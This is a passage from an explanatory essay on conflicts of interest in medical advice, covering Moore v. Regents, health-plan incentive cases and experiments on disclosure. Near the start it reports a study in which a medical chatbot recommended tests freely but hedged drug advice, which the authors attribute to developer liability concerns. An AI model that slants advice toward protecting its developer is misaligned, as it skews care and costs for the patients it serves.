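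Some of the fall in prescriptions may have protected patients. Antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines accounted for part of it, and there is good evidence that Chinese doctors overprescribe antibiotics. Patients offered the chatbot were no more likely than others to return to the hospital within two weeks. But nobody knows how many of the prescriptions that weren't written would have helped, whereas none of the visitors in the antibiotic experiments needed the drug. The chatbot was also probably not counteracting a sales incentive. Chen and colleagues note that doctors' pay no longer depended on drug sales and that hospitals could no longer mark up drugs.

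They attribute the chatbot's pattern of advice largely to developers' fear of liability. A developer might be sued if a drug its model recommended harmed someone, but patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the aims for its models. On this account, the developer has a stake in the advice even though it sells neither drugs nor tests.

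Chen and colleagues also gave the patients' opening messages to six other language models. All six recommended tests without warnings far more often than they did drugs, but the share of drug mentions without warnings ranged from 10% to 56%. This wide range suggests that the level of caution depends on developers' choices as well as medical evidence. Caution about drugs isn't necessarily a bias, since a careful adviser who could not examine the patient might also suggest tests first and warn about side effects.

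Patients could not check the chatbot's advice any better than their doctor's, so they arrived with a second adviser's opinion rather than knowledge of their own. A second adviser is most useful when its interests differ from the doctor's, because each may then expose the other's bias. It is less useful when both favour the same thing. If the woman with the bad back consulted a chatbot like this one and then saw a doctor who owned a scanner, both might recommend a scan.

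The effect on testing may also outlast access to the chatbot. Three to six months later, the difference in prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, a difference that was only marginally significant. In a survey that 13% of patients answered, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot said they would fully follow the doctor's advice, compared with about 90% of the others. Hospital records showed no difference in how many bought their drugs or completed their tests.

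### What remains even for experts

Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on well-informed patients as mixed. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) compared doctors with other patients in the US military's health system and found that the care doctors received followed clinical guidelines only slightly more closely, at best. Their study covered many kinds of care, including useful care that patients often miss. Johnson and Rehavi studied a single decision in which the incentive was clear and the patient could object on the spot. Knowledge probably helps most in decisions of that kind.

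Knowledge protected patients against only part of the problem. Outside the HMO's hospitals, 27% of California mothers who were doctors had a caesarean. Over the study period, the caesarean rate rose from about 20% to 32%, an increase several times larger than the gap between doctors and other mothers. Johnson and Rehavi doubt that patients' knowledge or doctors' incentives changed enough to explain the rise, and suggest hospital policies and standards of care as one possible cause. They add that even a patient who is a doctor can depart only so far from standard practice.

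Doctors also keep their profession's beliefs when they become patients. If surgeons sincerely overestimate how much an operation helps, they may choose it for themselves and their families as readily as they recommend it, which could help explain the high surgery rates that Bunker and Brown found. Researchers cannot detect a mistake that the whole profession shares by comparing doctors with other patients.

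Doctors who give birth probably also know how obstetricians are paid. The caesarean results therefore don't show how much these doctors benefit from understanding the treatment and how much from knowing about the obstetrician's financial stake. Disclosure would tell an ordinary patient only about the financial stake.

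## What did Moore v. Regents require doctors to disclose?

Patients rarely find out about a doctor's financial stake unless the doctor tells them. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that a doctor who asks for consent must disclose any personal interest that might affect medical judgment. The case concerned research on a patient's cells. Patients have had less success suing over more common stakes, such as a health plan's bonus for making fewer referrals.

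### What Moore alleged

The justices had to decide only whether John Moore's complaint, if true, gave him grounds to sue. They therefore accepted his version of events, which no court had tested at trial.

Moore went to the UCLA Medical Center in October 1976, shortly after learning that he had hairy-cell leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, confirmed the diagnosis after taking large amounts of blood and bone marrow. Three days after Moore's first visit, Golde told him that he had reason to fear for his life and recommended removing his spleen to slow the disease. Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation, Golde and a university researcher, Shirley Quan, arranged to take parts of the spleen to a research unit for work unrelated to Moore's care, but neither told him. Surgeons whom Moore did not sue removed the spleen on 20 October.

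Moore's white blood cells were valuable because they produced unusually large amounts of certain lymphokines, proteins that regulate the immune system, which made the genes for those proteins easier to find. By August 1979 Golde had developed a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely, from Moore's cells. The university applied for a patent in January 1981 and received it in March 1984. The patent named Golde and Quan as inventors, and under university policy they would share in any royalties.

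Golde also became a paid consultant to Genetics Institute and acquired the rights to 75,000 of its shares. The company agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years for exclusive access to the materials and research. The figure rose by $110,000 when the drug company Sandoz joined the agreement in 1982.

Moore kept travelling from his home in Seattle to Los Angeles until September 1983, because Golde had told him that the visits were necessary for his health and that the procedures could take place only there, under his direction. At each visit Golde took more samples, including blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. When Moore asked whether any of this had commercial value, the defendants repeatedly told him that it did not, and discouraged him from asking. They did tell him that they were doing purely academic research, but by Moore's account this was no longer true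 by May 1979, when Golde began looking into a patent.

Moore therefore consented to an operation he needed, whatever else Golde wanted from it, but also to later visits that, if his complaint was accurate, did nothing for his health.

### From control over one's body to the doctor's interests

The court started from three established principles, taken mainly from *Cobbs v. Grant*, its 1972 decision on informed consent. First, an adult of sound mind has the right to accept or refuse medical treatment. Second, consent is effective only if it is informed. Third, a doctor who asks for consent has a fiduciary duty to disclose all information material to the patient's decision. Under *Cobbs*, the patient's need for this information determines how much the doctor must disclose.

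The Supreme Court of California held that a doctor must disclose a research interest that might affect a treatment recommendation. Patients who sued for lack of informed consent had usually complained that a doctor hid a medical risk, but the court saw no reason to limit the doctrine to risks. Doctors are supposed to recommend treatment by weighing its benefits and risks to the patient. A doctor with a research interest might be tempted to order a test that is useful to science but does little or nothing for the patient. The interest is material because a reasonable patient would want to know that something other than the patient's health might have affected the recommendation.

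The court also pointed to laws that already reflected this concern. California's referral statute, as the court quoted it, bars a doctor from referring a patient to an organisation in which the doctor has a "significant beneficial interest" without first disclosing the interest in writing and telling the patient that they are free to go elsewhere. A Minnesota rule similarly requires written disclosure before the referral. Another California law required doctors who planned a medical experiment on a patient to name its sponsor, but the penalties were small, with a maximum of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $10,000 for a wilful one that exposed the patient to a known and substantial risk of serious injury.

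The court held that before a patient consents to a procedure, the doctor must disclose any research or economic interest that is unrelated to the patient's health but may affect the doctor's medical judgment. A patient whose doctor fails to do so can sue for lack of informed consent or breach of fiduciary duty.

Because the rule covers interests that "may" affect a doctor's judgment, a patient does not have to show that the interest changed the recommendation, which would be nearly impossible. The court also recognised that a doctor might take a research interest into account unconsciously. The rule therefore covers a surgeon who sincerely believes in a profitable operation. McGuire's definition of supplier-induced demand leaves that surgeon out.

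### What the duty leaves out

Golde argued that research on cells already removed could not affect a patient's medical interests. The court agreed only where the doctor first thought of the research after the operation, since the idea could not then have influenced his advice to operate. A plan formed beforehand might have influenced that advice. Moore could therefore sue over the operation, but not over the blood tests on his first day at UCLA, because he had not alleged that Golde already intended to exploit his cells at that point.

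The trial court thought Moore also needed to allege that the operation had no therapeutic purpose. The Supreme Court of California disagreed, even though it accepted that the operation was therapeutic. The university's patent application recorded that Moore's spleen was grossly enlarged and that his condition improved after its removal. A patient is entitled to know about a doctor's personal reason for a procedure even when the doctor also has a good medical reason.

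The justices acknowledged that disclosure could do harm by distracting patients from their own health. A man with leukaemia might be so angry about a doctor's research plans that he refused an operation he needed. The court answered that patients, not doctors, have the right to decide where their interests lie. (Experimenters have since tested how people respond to such disclosures.)

*Cobbs* had allowed doctors to say less about risks when the information would upset a patient too much to weigh the decision calmly. In a footnote in *Moore*, the court explained that this exception was meant for a doctor acting solely in the patient's interests. A doctor who orders a procedure partly for research cannot stay silent on the ground that the patient might object to the research.

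The same footnote contains a potentially large exception. A research interest might play such a small part in recommending a medically justified procedure that it would not be material, just as doctors need not mention remote risks. In practice, the doctor is the first to judge whether the interest is material. Doctors who are sure their interests don't sway them will tend to conclude they have nothing to disclose, and a patient who is told nothing has no reason to question that conclusion.

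In another footnote, the court explained that by "fiduciary" it meant only that a doctor must disclose all facts material to the patient's decision. The doctor is not the patient's financial adviser and does not have to look after the patient's share of any profit. Traditional trust law is much stricter. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), a case about health plans, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a legal treatise under which a trustee may not even take a position where the trustee would benefit from violating the duty to the beneficiaries. The California rule lets a doctor keep such a position as long as the patient knows about it.

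The court rejected Moore's other claim, that the defendants had wrongfully taken his property. The majority thought that allowing this claim would threaten medical research by exposing scientists to lawsuits even if they had used the cells in good faith, and that the duty to disclose gave patients enough protection.

### Proving that the stake mattered

Justice Stanley Mosk dissented. He agreed that doctors must disclose such interests, but gave three reasons for thinking that a lawsuit for failing to do so was a poor substitute for a property claim.

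Mosk's first objection was that patients would seldom win. A patient who sues over missing information has to prove that the doctor's silence caused the injury, which under *Cobbs* means showing that the patient would have refused the treatment if the doctor had disclosed the information. The patient's own word is not enough, because someone whose treatment has gone badly can easily believe in hindsight that they would have refused it. Mosk wrote that the patient must also prove that no reasonably prudent person in the same circumstances would have consented.

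Proving that a patient would have refused treatment if fully informed is difficult even when the undisclosed fact is a physical danger. Mosk cited a 1976 case in which a patient could not show that he would have refused an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries if he had known that it could cause a stroke. A research plan is a much weaker reason to refuse. Moore had leukaemia and a grossly enlarged spleen, and the operation saved or at least prolonged his life. Mosk thought no jury was likely to believe that a prudent person would have turned it down because the doctor wanted to study the spleen afterwards, so he called the threat of such a lawsuit "largely a paper tiger".

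The objection is weaker for the later visits, because a prudent person who knew that the samples served only Golde's research would have had little reason to keep travelling from Seattle to give them. The causation requirement therefore gives the most protection to doctors who had a good medical reason for their recommendations.

This test also makes it hard to sue over treatments that sensible people might accept or refuse. Suppose the woman with the bad back agrees to surgery and later learns that her surgeon owns a share of the surgery centre. Of 100 prudent patients in her position, perhaps 40 would have refused if they had known, and she might well be one of them. But she cannot prove that no prudent person would have agreed. The standard California jury instruction that Mosk quoted is slightly easier to satisfy, because it depends on what "a reasonably prudent person" would have done.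 She would probably lose under that test too, since 60 of the 100 would still have gone ahead. Yet Clemens and Gottlieb found that fees affect treatment most when the decision is close.

The Minnesota Court of Appeals' *D.A.B. v. Brown* (1997) shows how a claim can fail for lack of proven harm even when the undisclosed interest is illegal. A Minneapolis specialist had prescribed Protropin, a synthetic growth hormone, to more than 200 patients. Treatment could cost $20,000 to $30,000 a year. The drug's distributor pleaded guilty to mail fraud and admitted paying the doctor to refer patients who needed the drug and related services to it. A jury convicted the doctor of taking kickbacks, but the trial judge ordered a new trial because the jury had not been impartial.

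Six patients and their parents sued, arguing that courts should hold doctors to the same fiduciary standard as lawyers. Under that standard, they would have had six years to sue instead of two, and would not have had to show that a prudent patient would have refused the drug. The court would also have presumed that they were injured, and could have made the defendants hand over their profits.

The judges agreed that medical advice should be free of self-serving financial considerations, and called the duty to disclose kickbacks "a classic informed consent issue". But they treated the lawsuit as an ordinary malpractice claim, which requires actual harm. They dismissed the case because the families had sued too late and had not alleged that the drug was inappropriate or harmful, or that they would have stopped using it if they had known about the payments.

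A reasonable argument for this result is that if the children needed the hormone and did well on it, the kickbacks did not injure them medically, and prosecutors and the state medical board could still punish the doctor. But patients usually can't tell whether they needed a treatment, so requiring them to prove harm puts the burden on the people least able to meet it. Making the doctor give up the profit would have avoided this problem, because the doctor's gain is much easier to measure than the effect of the advice.

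### A right to refuse, but only against the doctor

Mosk's second objection was that disclosure gives a patient only a right to refuse. Moore could have kept the defendants from commercialising his cells by refusing the procedures, but he could not have agreed on condition that he share the proceeds. Mosk thought fairness required giving him that option, since his cells were indispensable to the product.

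This objection is more about dividing profits than about getting good advice. A share of the proceeds could have made Moore's decision harder by giving him a financial reason to accept procedures that did nothing for his health. But Mosk was right that a veto is a limited power, because a man who needs his spleen removed would risk his health by refusing the operation to object to his doctor's plans.

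Mosk's third objection was that the duty binds only the treating doctor. The majority accepted that the university, Quan and the two companies had no duty to obtain Moore's informed consent, because none of them was his physician. Moore could hold them responsible only for what Golde did, for example by showing that one of them was liable as Golde's employer. The majority did not decide whether Moore had alleged enough to do that. Mosk pointed out that those outside the doctor-patient relationship may take a larger part in exploiting a patient's tissue than the doctor does, and profit more from it.

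A later decision by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc.* (2003), bore out this objection. Parents of children with Canavan disease, a fatal genetic disorder, had given a researcher tissue samples, money and help in finding other families. He isolated the gene in 1993. The defendants applied for a patent without telling the families, and the hospital then used it to restrict testing for the disease and charge royalties. The court held that the researcher had no duty to disclose his economic interests, and distinguished Moore's case because this researcher had not treated any of the plaintiffs.

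The court let the families proceed with only one claim, that the hospital had unjustly enriched itself, because they had invested their own time and money in what amounted to a joint project. This partly answers Mosk's second and third objections, but most patients contribute nothing comparable to their doctor's business.

### Who must disclose a health plan's incentives?

Health plans that reward doctors for providing less care raised a different question, because a doctor who decides against a test does not have to ask for consent.

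In *Shea v. Esensten* (1997), the Eighth Circuit placed the duty to disclose on the health plan. Patrick Shea was forty and had a family history of heart disease. According to his widow's complaint, he told his family doctor about chest pains and offered to pay for a cardiologist himself, but the doctor persuaded him that he was too young and had too few symptoms to need one. He died of heart failure a few months later. His plan, Medica, paid primary care doctors a bonus for referring few patients to specialists and reduced their fees if they referred too many. His widow said that if he had known this, he would have seen a cardiologist at his own expense.

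The judges applied ERISA, the federal law that governs employee benefit plans. They held that a plan breaches its fiduciary duty if it fails to disclose financial incentives that discourage doctors from making essential referrals. Patients have to rely on their doctor's advice about whether to see a specialist, so they must know if the plan has given the doctor a reason to advise against it.

The Eighth Circuit noted in a second decision, *Shea v. Esensten* (2000), that Medica had eventually settled. According to a published summary, *ERISA* (2021), that decision also allowed a state-law claim that the doctors had misrepresented their incentives.

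The malpractice claim against the doctors went to trial, where the evidence differed from the allegations. According to the Minnesota Court of Appeals in *Shea v. Esensten* (2001), the medical records did not show that Shea had asked to see a cardiologist, and one of the doctors testified that he would have referred Shea if Shea had insisted. The doctors had referred him to a stomach specialist. One expert thought a cardiologist would not have treated him any differently. The jury found the doctors not at fault. The evidence at a trial might have differed just as much from Moore's allegations.

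The trial judge excluded evidence of the bonuses, and the appeals court agreed because the widow had not shown a plausible link between the plan's contracts and her husband's care. Malpractice depends on whether a doctor departed from accepted standards, not on why. The court contrasted this with a Pennsylvania case in which a surgeon had invested in the company that made the screws used in a patient's operation. The judge in that case found the investment relevant to whether the patient had given informed consent. The Minnesota judges also noted that a state law expressly exempts doctors from any duty to tell patients about capitation contracts. Minnesota doctors must therefore disclose a stake in a clinic to which they refer a patient, but need not disclose a contract that pays them more when they don't refer.

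Cynthia Herdrich, whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, objected to the incentive itself. Her doctor found an inflamed mass in her abdomen but made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at the plan's own facility more than 50 miles away. Her appendix ruptured during the wait, and a jury awarded her $35,000 for malpractice. She also argued that the plan had violated its fiduciary duty under ERISA by paying its physician owners the profit from limiting care.

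The justices unanimously rejected this claim. They reasoned that every plan that provides care for a fixed fee has to ration it and needs some way of encouraging doctors to do so. Rationing makes ruptured appendixes more likely and unnecessary appendectomies less likely, and the justices thought legislators were better placed than judges to choose between those risks. In a footnote, they said one could still argue that a plan has to disclose such incentives. Herdrich was no longer making that argument, so the court neither endorsed nor overruled the Eighth Circuit's view.

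The Illinois Supreme Court considered the individual doctor's duty in *Neade v. Portes* (2000). At 37, Anthony Neade had chest pain and several risk factors for heart disease. His doctor, Steven Portes, relied on earlier tests that had appeared normal. Two part-time colleagues recommended an angiogram, a more specific test for blocked arteries, but Portes did not authorise it. Neade died in 1991 after a massive heart attack.

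His widow alleged that the health plan gave Portes's group $75,000 a year for referrals and outside tests. The doctors kept 60% of whatever was left, so they would gain $600 by not ordering a $1,000 test. If the money ran out, they had to pay for further tests themselves. She said she would have sought a second opinion if she had known about this arrangement.

The majority held that she could sue for malpractice but not separately for breach of fiduciary duty. To win the fiduciary claim, she would have to prove that she would have consulted another doctor, that this doctor would have ordered an angiogram, that it would have revealed the problem, and that treatment could have prevented the heart attack. Proving what another doctor would have done requires expert evidence about reasonable medical practice, so the majority thought the two claims amounted to the same thing.

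Chief Justice Harrison replied in dissent that a jury could find that Portes had met the medical standard but had still wronged his patient by hiding the payment. This seems right, because reasonable doctors can disagree about whether a test is necessary, and two of Portes's own colleagues had wanted this one. A patient who knows about the incentive can look for a doctor who disagrees, even if the first doctor's view is defensible. Malpractice law gives no remedy to a patient who lost that opportunity because of advice within the accepted range.

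The majority also had practical reasons. A primary care doctor in a large city might have contracts with a dozen or more plans, and some specialists with as many as a hundred. Illinois had also just passed a law requiring plans to describe their financial arrangements with doctors to any member who asked in writing. Harrison answered that doctors could easily keep track of how they were paid, and that patients who trust their doctors do not think to ask. His second point is stronger, because a patient has to suspect an incentive before requesting a description of it. His first matters less, since a doctor who really could not remember a plan's terms would be less likely to follow them.

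The *Neade v. Portes* majority also distinguished Moore's case. It considered Golde's alleged conduct far more serious. It also reasoned that Moore could have learned about the planned research only from his doctor, while an Illinois patient could ask the health plan about financial incentives. But Neade died more than eight years before the Illinois disclosure law took effect.

### Does the duty cover an ordinary fee?

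The California rule is worded broadly enough to cover a surgeon's fee, an economic interest that may affect the surgeon's judgment. The Supreme Court of California also quoted an earlier opinion that a sick patient should not have to suspect that a profit motive influences the doctor.

Neither Moore nor the later cases required doctors to disclose an ordinary fee for a service. The cases concerned research, patents, kickbacks and bonuses for withholding care, which patients would be unlikely to guess. Most people already know that surgeons charge for surgery, so telling them would add little. In Herdrich, the U.S. Supreme Court described professional obligation, not disclosure, as the check on the incentive that fee-for-service creates.

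The trial judge in Shea's case thought employees already realised that referrals to outside specialists cost their doctors money. The Eighth Circuit replied that, even so, employees would not have known about the bonuses and penalties. On this reasoning, a doctor need not tell patients that fees exist, but might have to explain payment terms that patients would not expect. An oncologist's profit margin on a chemotherapy drug, for example, seems more like a hidden bonus than a consultation fee, because few patients know about it.

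The difference in a surgeon's earnings between operating and advising a patient to wait is harder to classify. A patient can guess which pays more but probably not by how much, and the amount could affect her trust in the advice. If the woman with the bad back lived in California, the referral statute would probably entitle her to written notice of her surgeon's share in the surgery centre. She would have a much weaker claim to be told how much more the surgeon earns if she agrees to the operation.

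## Does telling patients about the conflict protect them?

Suppose the woman with the bad back receives written notice that her surgeon owns a share of the surgery centre. The notice can help her only if she takes it in and discounts the surgeon's advice by about the right amount. It could also change the advice, because a surgeon who has to disclose a stake might become more careful or push harder. Researchers have studied these effects, mostly in experiments where strangers advised each other for small prizes, and occasionally with patients in clinics.

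Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure would probably work if everyone were perfectly rational and well informed. Patients would discount biased advice, and advisers who wanted patients to listen would avoid conflicts of interest. Most of the researchers' own experiments suggest that people behave differently.

### Whether patients notice

American drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the payments online. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* found that only about 3% of patients knew whether their own doctor was on the list. It also found that people's trust in their own doctors fell by 2.7% where public disclosure was new, compared with three states that already had disclosure laws. Since so few people knew about their own doctor, most of this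 fall probably came from a general suspicion that affected doctors who took nothing as much as doctors who took a lot, which doesn't help a patient work out which advice to question.

People also tend to think that conflicts of interest affect other people's doctors more than their own. *Knowledge, Beliefs and Attitudes of Patients and the General Public*, a review of twenty studies, found that patients were less aware of their own doctor's dealings with industry than of doctors' dealings in general. Many of the studies were weak, but the finding fits the trust survey, in which people trusted their own doctor much more than they trusted the profession.

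A letter reaches more patients than a website. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial with 1,903 patients at a large American academic hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Some patients received an ordinary appointment reminder, and others received one that disclosed the doctor's financial ties, in some cases with an explanation of their risks or benefits. The disclosure clearly improved patients' knowledge. In a survey after the appointment, 57% of patients who had been sent it knew about their doctor's ties, which is a good result for a single letter but still left many unaware.

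### Whether advisers become more careful

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins and paid them for accuracy. Each guesser received a suggestion from an adviser who had better information about the jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the guessers'.

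*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested two explanations for why advisers might give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. Ottaviani and Squintani's model similarly predicts that advisers exaggerate more when fewer people take them literally. The other explanation is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

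The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged deliberately biased advice less unethical if it followed a disclosure. Among advisers who strategically changed their advice because of disclosure, many exaggerated more, but a smaller group toned their advice down because they thought people would dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

The main 2011 experiment replaced coin jars with the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh, and again the people being advised earned less when they knew about the adviser's conflict. Sunita Sah later repeated it and confirmed that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict. She found little or no sign that disclosure made the estimates of the people they advised higher or less accurate, but when she combined the results of both experiments, those people did earn less with disclosure.

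In experiments published in 2019, Sah found that disclosing a conflict could make advice more or less biased, depending on the setting. Members of the public who played financial advisers tended to give more biased advice after disclosure, while those who played medical advisers tended to give less biased advice. Disclosure also typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers. Sah argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of the norms of their role. If the norm is to put the client first, as Arrow thought patients expected of doctors, the reminder improves the advice.

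Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, dispute this evidence. In some of Sah's designs, the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the other person, so they could recommend the worse one only by lying, while the financial advisers could plausibly believe what they recommended. The difference in bias may therefore have arisen because the financial advisers could excuse bad advice more easily, not because of medical norms. Cain and Banker argue that where Sah removed this difference in design, the results show only that medical norms can make disclosure discourage deliberate lying.

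They make a similar objection to two earlier experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt let advisers build reputations over several rounds, but the range of true values was so narrow that feedback often exposed a lie. Church and Kuang let people punish bad advisers, and every guilty adviser they chose to punish was penalised. Patients have no comparable way to find out that an operation was unnecessary. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

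Cain helped run the original experiments and so has an interest in defending them, but the objection is good. A reminder of professional duty may well stop a surgeon from recommending an operation they know is pointless. It is much less likely to help if the surgeon sincerely overrates the operation, because such a surgeon already believes the advice puts the patient first.

### Whether patients discount the advice enough

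Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, measured both the advice and the response to it. An adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and knew that 409 were filled. The other person saw only nine dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots in the whole grid to within ten. The adviser earned $5 if the estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by at least 100.

| Average error, in dots above the true number | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
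|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 29 | 92 |
| Other person's estimate | 14 | 100 |

People who knew about the conflict said they trusted the advice less. Yet their average estimate was slightly higher than the average suggestion, while people who did not know about it guessed somewhat lower than their advisers suggested. The estimates varied a lot, so these small gaps may be due to chance. But there is no sign that the people who trusted the advice less also discounted it in their estimates.

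One reason disclosure may not protect patients is that people find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. Cain and Banker cite research in which advice influenced people even after a clear warning that it was random. Another reason is that a patient who knows about a financial stake still doesn't know how much it has affected the advice. An honest surgeon and one who recommends many needless operations might own equal shares in the same surgery centre, so a patient could not tell from a notice about the share which kind of surgeon she had.

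People can also discount advice too much after a disclosure. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare conflicts, describes experiments by Sah and colleagues in which disclosure reduced trust even when the adviser's interests matched the client's and the advice was good. The exception was a doctor who advised against a test that would have earned a fee. Disclosure increased trust in that doctor, which is reasonable because the doctor was giving up money.

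A second adviser without a conflict can help people use a disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues report that in one of the 2011 experiments, people with a single conflicted adviser took the advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. When they also had advice from someone without a conflict, they gave the conflicted advice less weight. But they seemed to do this only if they received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A patient who gets a second opinion usually hears it weeks after the first, and may not know how either doctor is paid.

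### The burden of disclosure

Knowing about an adviser's stake can also make the advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) is named for the pressure people feel to follow advice because the adviser has revealed a stake in it. The researchers recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A's top prize was a $20 voucher, while die B offered nothing worth more than $5, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred die A. Some advisers could win a prize only if the chooser took die B. The researchers told some of these advisers to disclose this in writing and the others to keep it secret. Choosers could read both lists of prizes and chose in front of the adviser.

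Most of the conflicted advisers recommended die B. Of the choosers who received that advice, 53% followed it when the adviser kept the conflict secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help the adviser and were more uncomfortable refusing.

This pressure has two sources. The researchers call one the panhandler effect, because a disclosure can sound like a request for a favour. The other is insinuation anxiety, the fear that refusing will look like an accusation. A patient may decline to join a drug trial simply because she is happy with the drug she already takes. But if the doctor has just mentioned a fee for enrolling her, she may worry that refusing will imply the doctor is corrupt.

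The advisers may have felt less guilty after disclosing. Advisers whose choosers took die B could then pick either die for themselves. Of those who had disclosed the conflict, 62% picked the better die, which they had usually just advised against, compared with 33% of those who had kept the conflict secret. In a second experiment with larger prizes, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

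Further experiments varied the prizes, who made the disclosure and when people chose. In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019) also tested the effect on a ferry. A man in business clothes offered passengers $5 to answer a short survey, then let them exchange the money for a lottery worth $4.72 on average. He earned 50 cents whenever someone took the lottery. Only 8% took it when he gave no advice. The table shows how many people took the worse option after an adviser recommended it.

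| Experiment | Conflict kept secret | Adviser disclosed it | Disclosure with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice, small prizes | 53% | 81% | not tested |
| Dice, larger prizes | 36% | 82% | not tested |
| Dice, with prizes only the adviser knew about | 64% | 87% | not tested |
| Dice, disclosure from an outside source | not tested | 84% | 52% |
| Dice, chance to reconsider in private | 28% | 88% | 50% |
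| Ferry lottery | 20% | 42% | not tested |

Larger prizes made people more likely to reject bad advice when the conflict was secret, but not when the adviser had disclosed it. The effect was smaller but still present when the adviser knew something the chooser did not, as a doctor does.

The ferry experiment found the effect only among women. Disclosure raised the share of women who took the lottery from 15% to 47%, while the share of men was 32% without disclosure and 29% with it. The same middle-aged man advised all the passengers, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference came from the passengers' sex or from how they saw him. Following his advice also cost them only 28 cents on average, and people might resist more if the advice concerned their own spine.

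Choosers felt less pressure when an outside source disclosed the conflict, because they no longer had to respond to the adviser's own request. In another dice experiment, 92% of choosers followed bad advice after the adviser disclosed the conflict in person. When the researchers disclosed it instead, 72% followed the advice if they knew the adviser was aware of the disclosure, and 47% did if they knew the adviser was unaware of it. Trust was about equally low in all three groups, so the drop came from less pressure rather than greater suspicion.

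A chance to reconsider also helped. Of those who had taken the worse die in front of an adviser who had disclosed the conflict, 43% switched once the adviser left. But privacy did not remove the pressure completely. Among people who chose alone from the start, 59% followed bad advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict, compared with 15% if the adviser had not.

None of these safeguards clearly made people less likely to follow bad advice than they were when the conflict stayed secret. This is partly because the researchers designed the experiments so that most choosers could see for themselves that die A was better. Disclosure could therefore add pressure but little useful information. A patient who cannot judge an operation has more to gain from knowing about the surgeon's financial stake.

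*Insinuation Anxiety* also includes three experiments with imagined medical decisions, which had different results. In one, 785 people listened to a doctor recommend either an early colonoscopy or minor surgery at a distant surgery centre instead of a nearby hospital. Those who heard the doctor disclose a payment for the colonoscopy or a share in the surgery centre trusted the doctor less and worried more about seeming to accuse the doctor of bias. But they said they were less likely to follow the advice, averaging 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 among people who heard no disclosure. The average was 2.9 among people who instead received a written notice from the receptionist. In the other two experiments, disclosure either reduced people's stated willingness to follow the advice or made no difference.

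The researchers suspect that people who only imagine a consultation underestimate how awkward it is to refuse. That is plausible, but patients may also feel less obliged to help a doctor earn a fee than to help a stranger win a prize. In the colonoscopy and surgery scenarios, people had less desire to help the doctor after the disclosure. The experiments with real choices show that disclosure creates a burden, but it remains uncertain how strong that burden is in a surgeon's office. It is probably strongest for a patient who has to answer on the spot. The woman with the bad back had a week to think about her operation, which gave her some of the privacy that helped the choosers.

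### When disclosure makes the adviser seem more expert

Doctors can be biased toward their own specialty's treatment even when money is not a factor. According to the University of Utah (2016), 79% of male surgeons in one survey would choose surgery if they had early prostate cancer themselves, while 92% of radiation oncologists would choose radiation. Some surgeons warn patients about this bias.

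Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, analysed recorded consultations between surgeons and 219 men with prostate cancer at four Veterans Affairs hospitals. Surgeons acknowledged a bias toward surgery to 35 of the men, and 25 of them (71%) chose surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184 (26%). The two groups had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery beforehand.

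These figures overstate the effect of disclosure, because the surgeons who acknowledged a bias also recommended surgery more strongly. Disclosing the bias may have made them feel free to push harder, or they may have disclosed it because they already intended to push. In either case, their stronger recommendations would widen the gap between the groups.

A randomised experiment avoided this problem by showing 447 men videos of an actor playing a surgeon. The men did not have prostate cancer but were similar in age and ethnicity to the patients. Of those who saw the surgeon disclose a bias, 74% chose surgery over radiation, compared with 64% of those who did not. They had noticed the warning, since 66% thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of the others. But they also had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise, which explained their greater willingness to have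 surgery.

The wording probably contributed, because it combined a warning with a claim to expertise. The actor admitted a bias and also reminded the men that a surgeon knows more about surgery than about radiation. The researchers took these words from a real consultation, so they are realistic, but a plainer admission of bias might have had less effect.

The ten extra men in every hundred did not necessarily make a mistake, because surgery and radiation are similarly effective for this kind of cancer. But the surgeon's admission should have prompted them to consider the alternatives more seriously, and instead it moved them toward the surgeon's preference. Patients could respond the same way when a doctor discloses a financial stake. Loewenstein and colleagues note that patients may see company payments to a doctor as a sign of professional standing.

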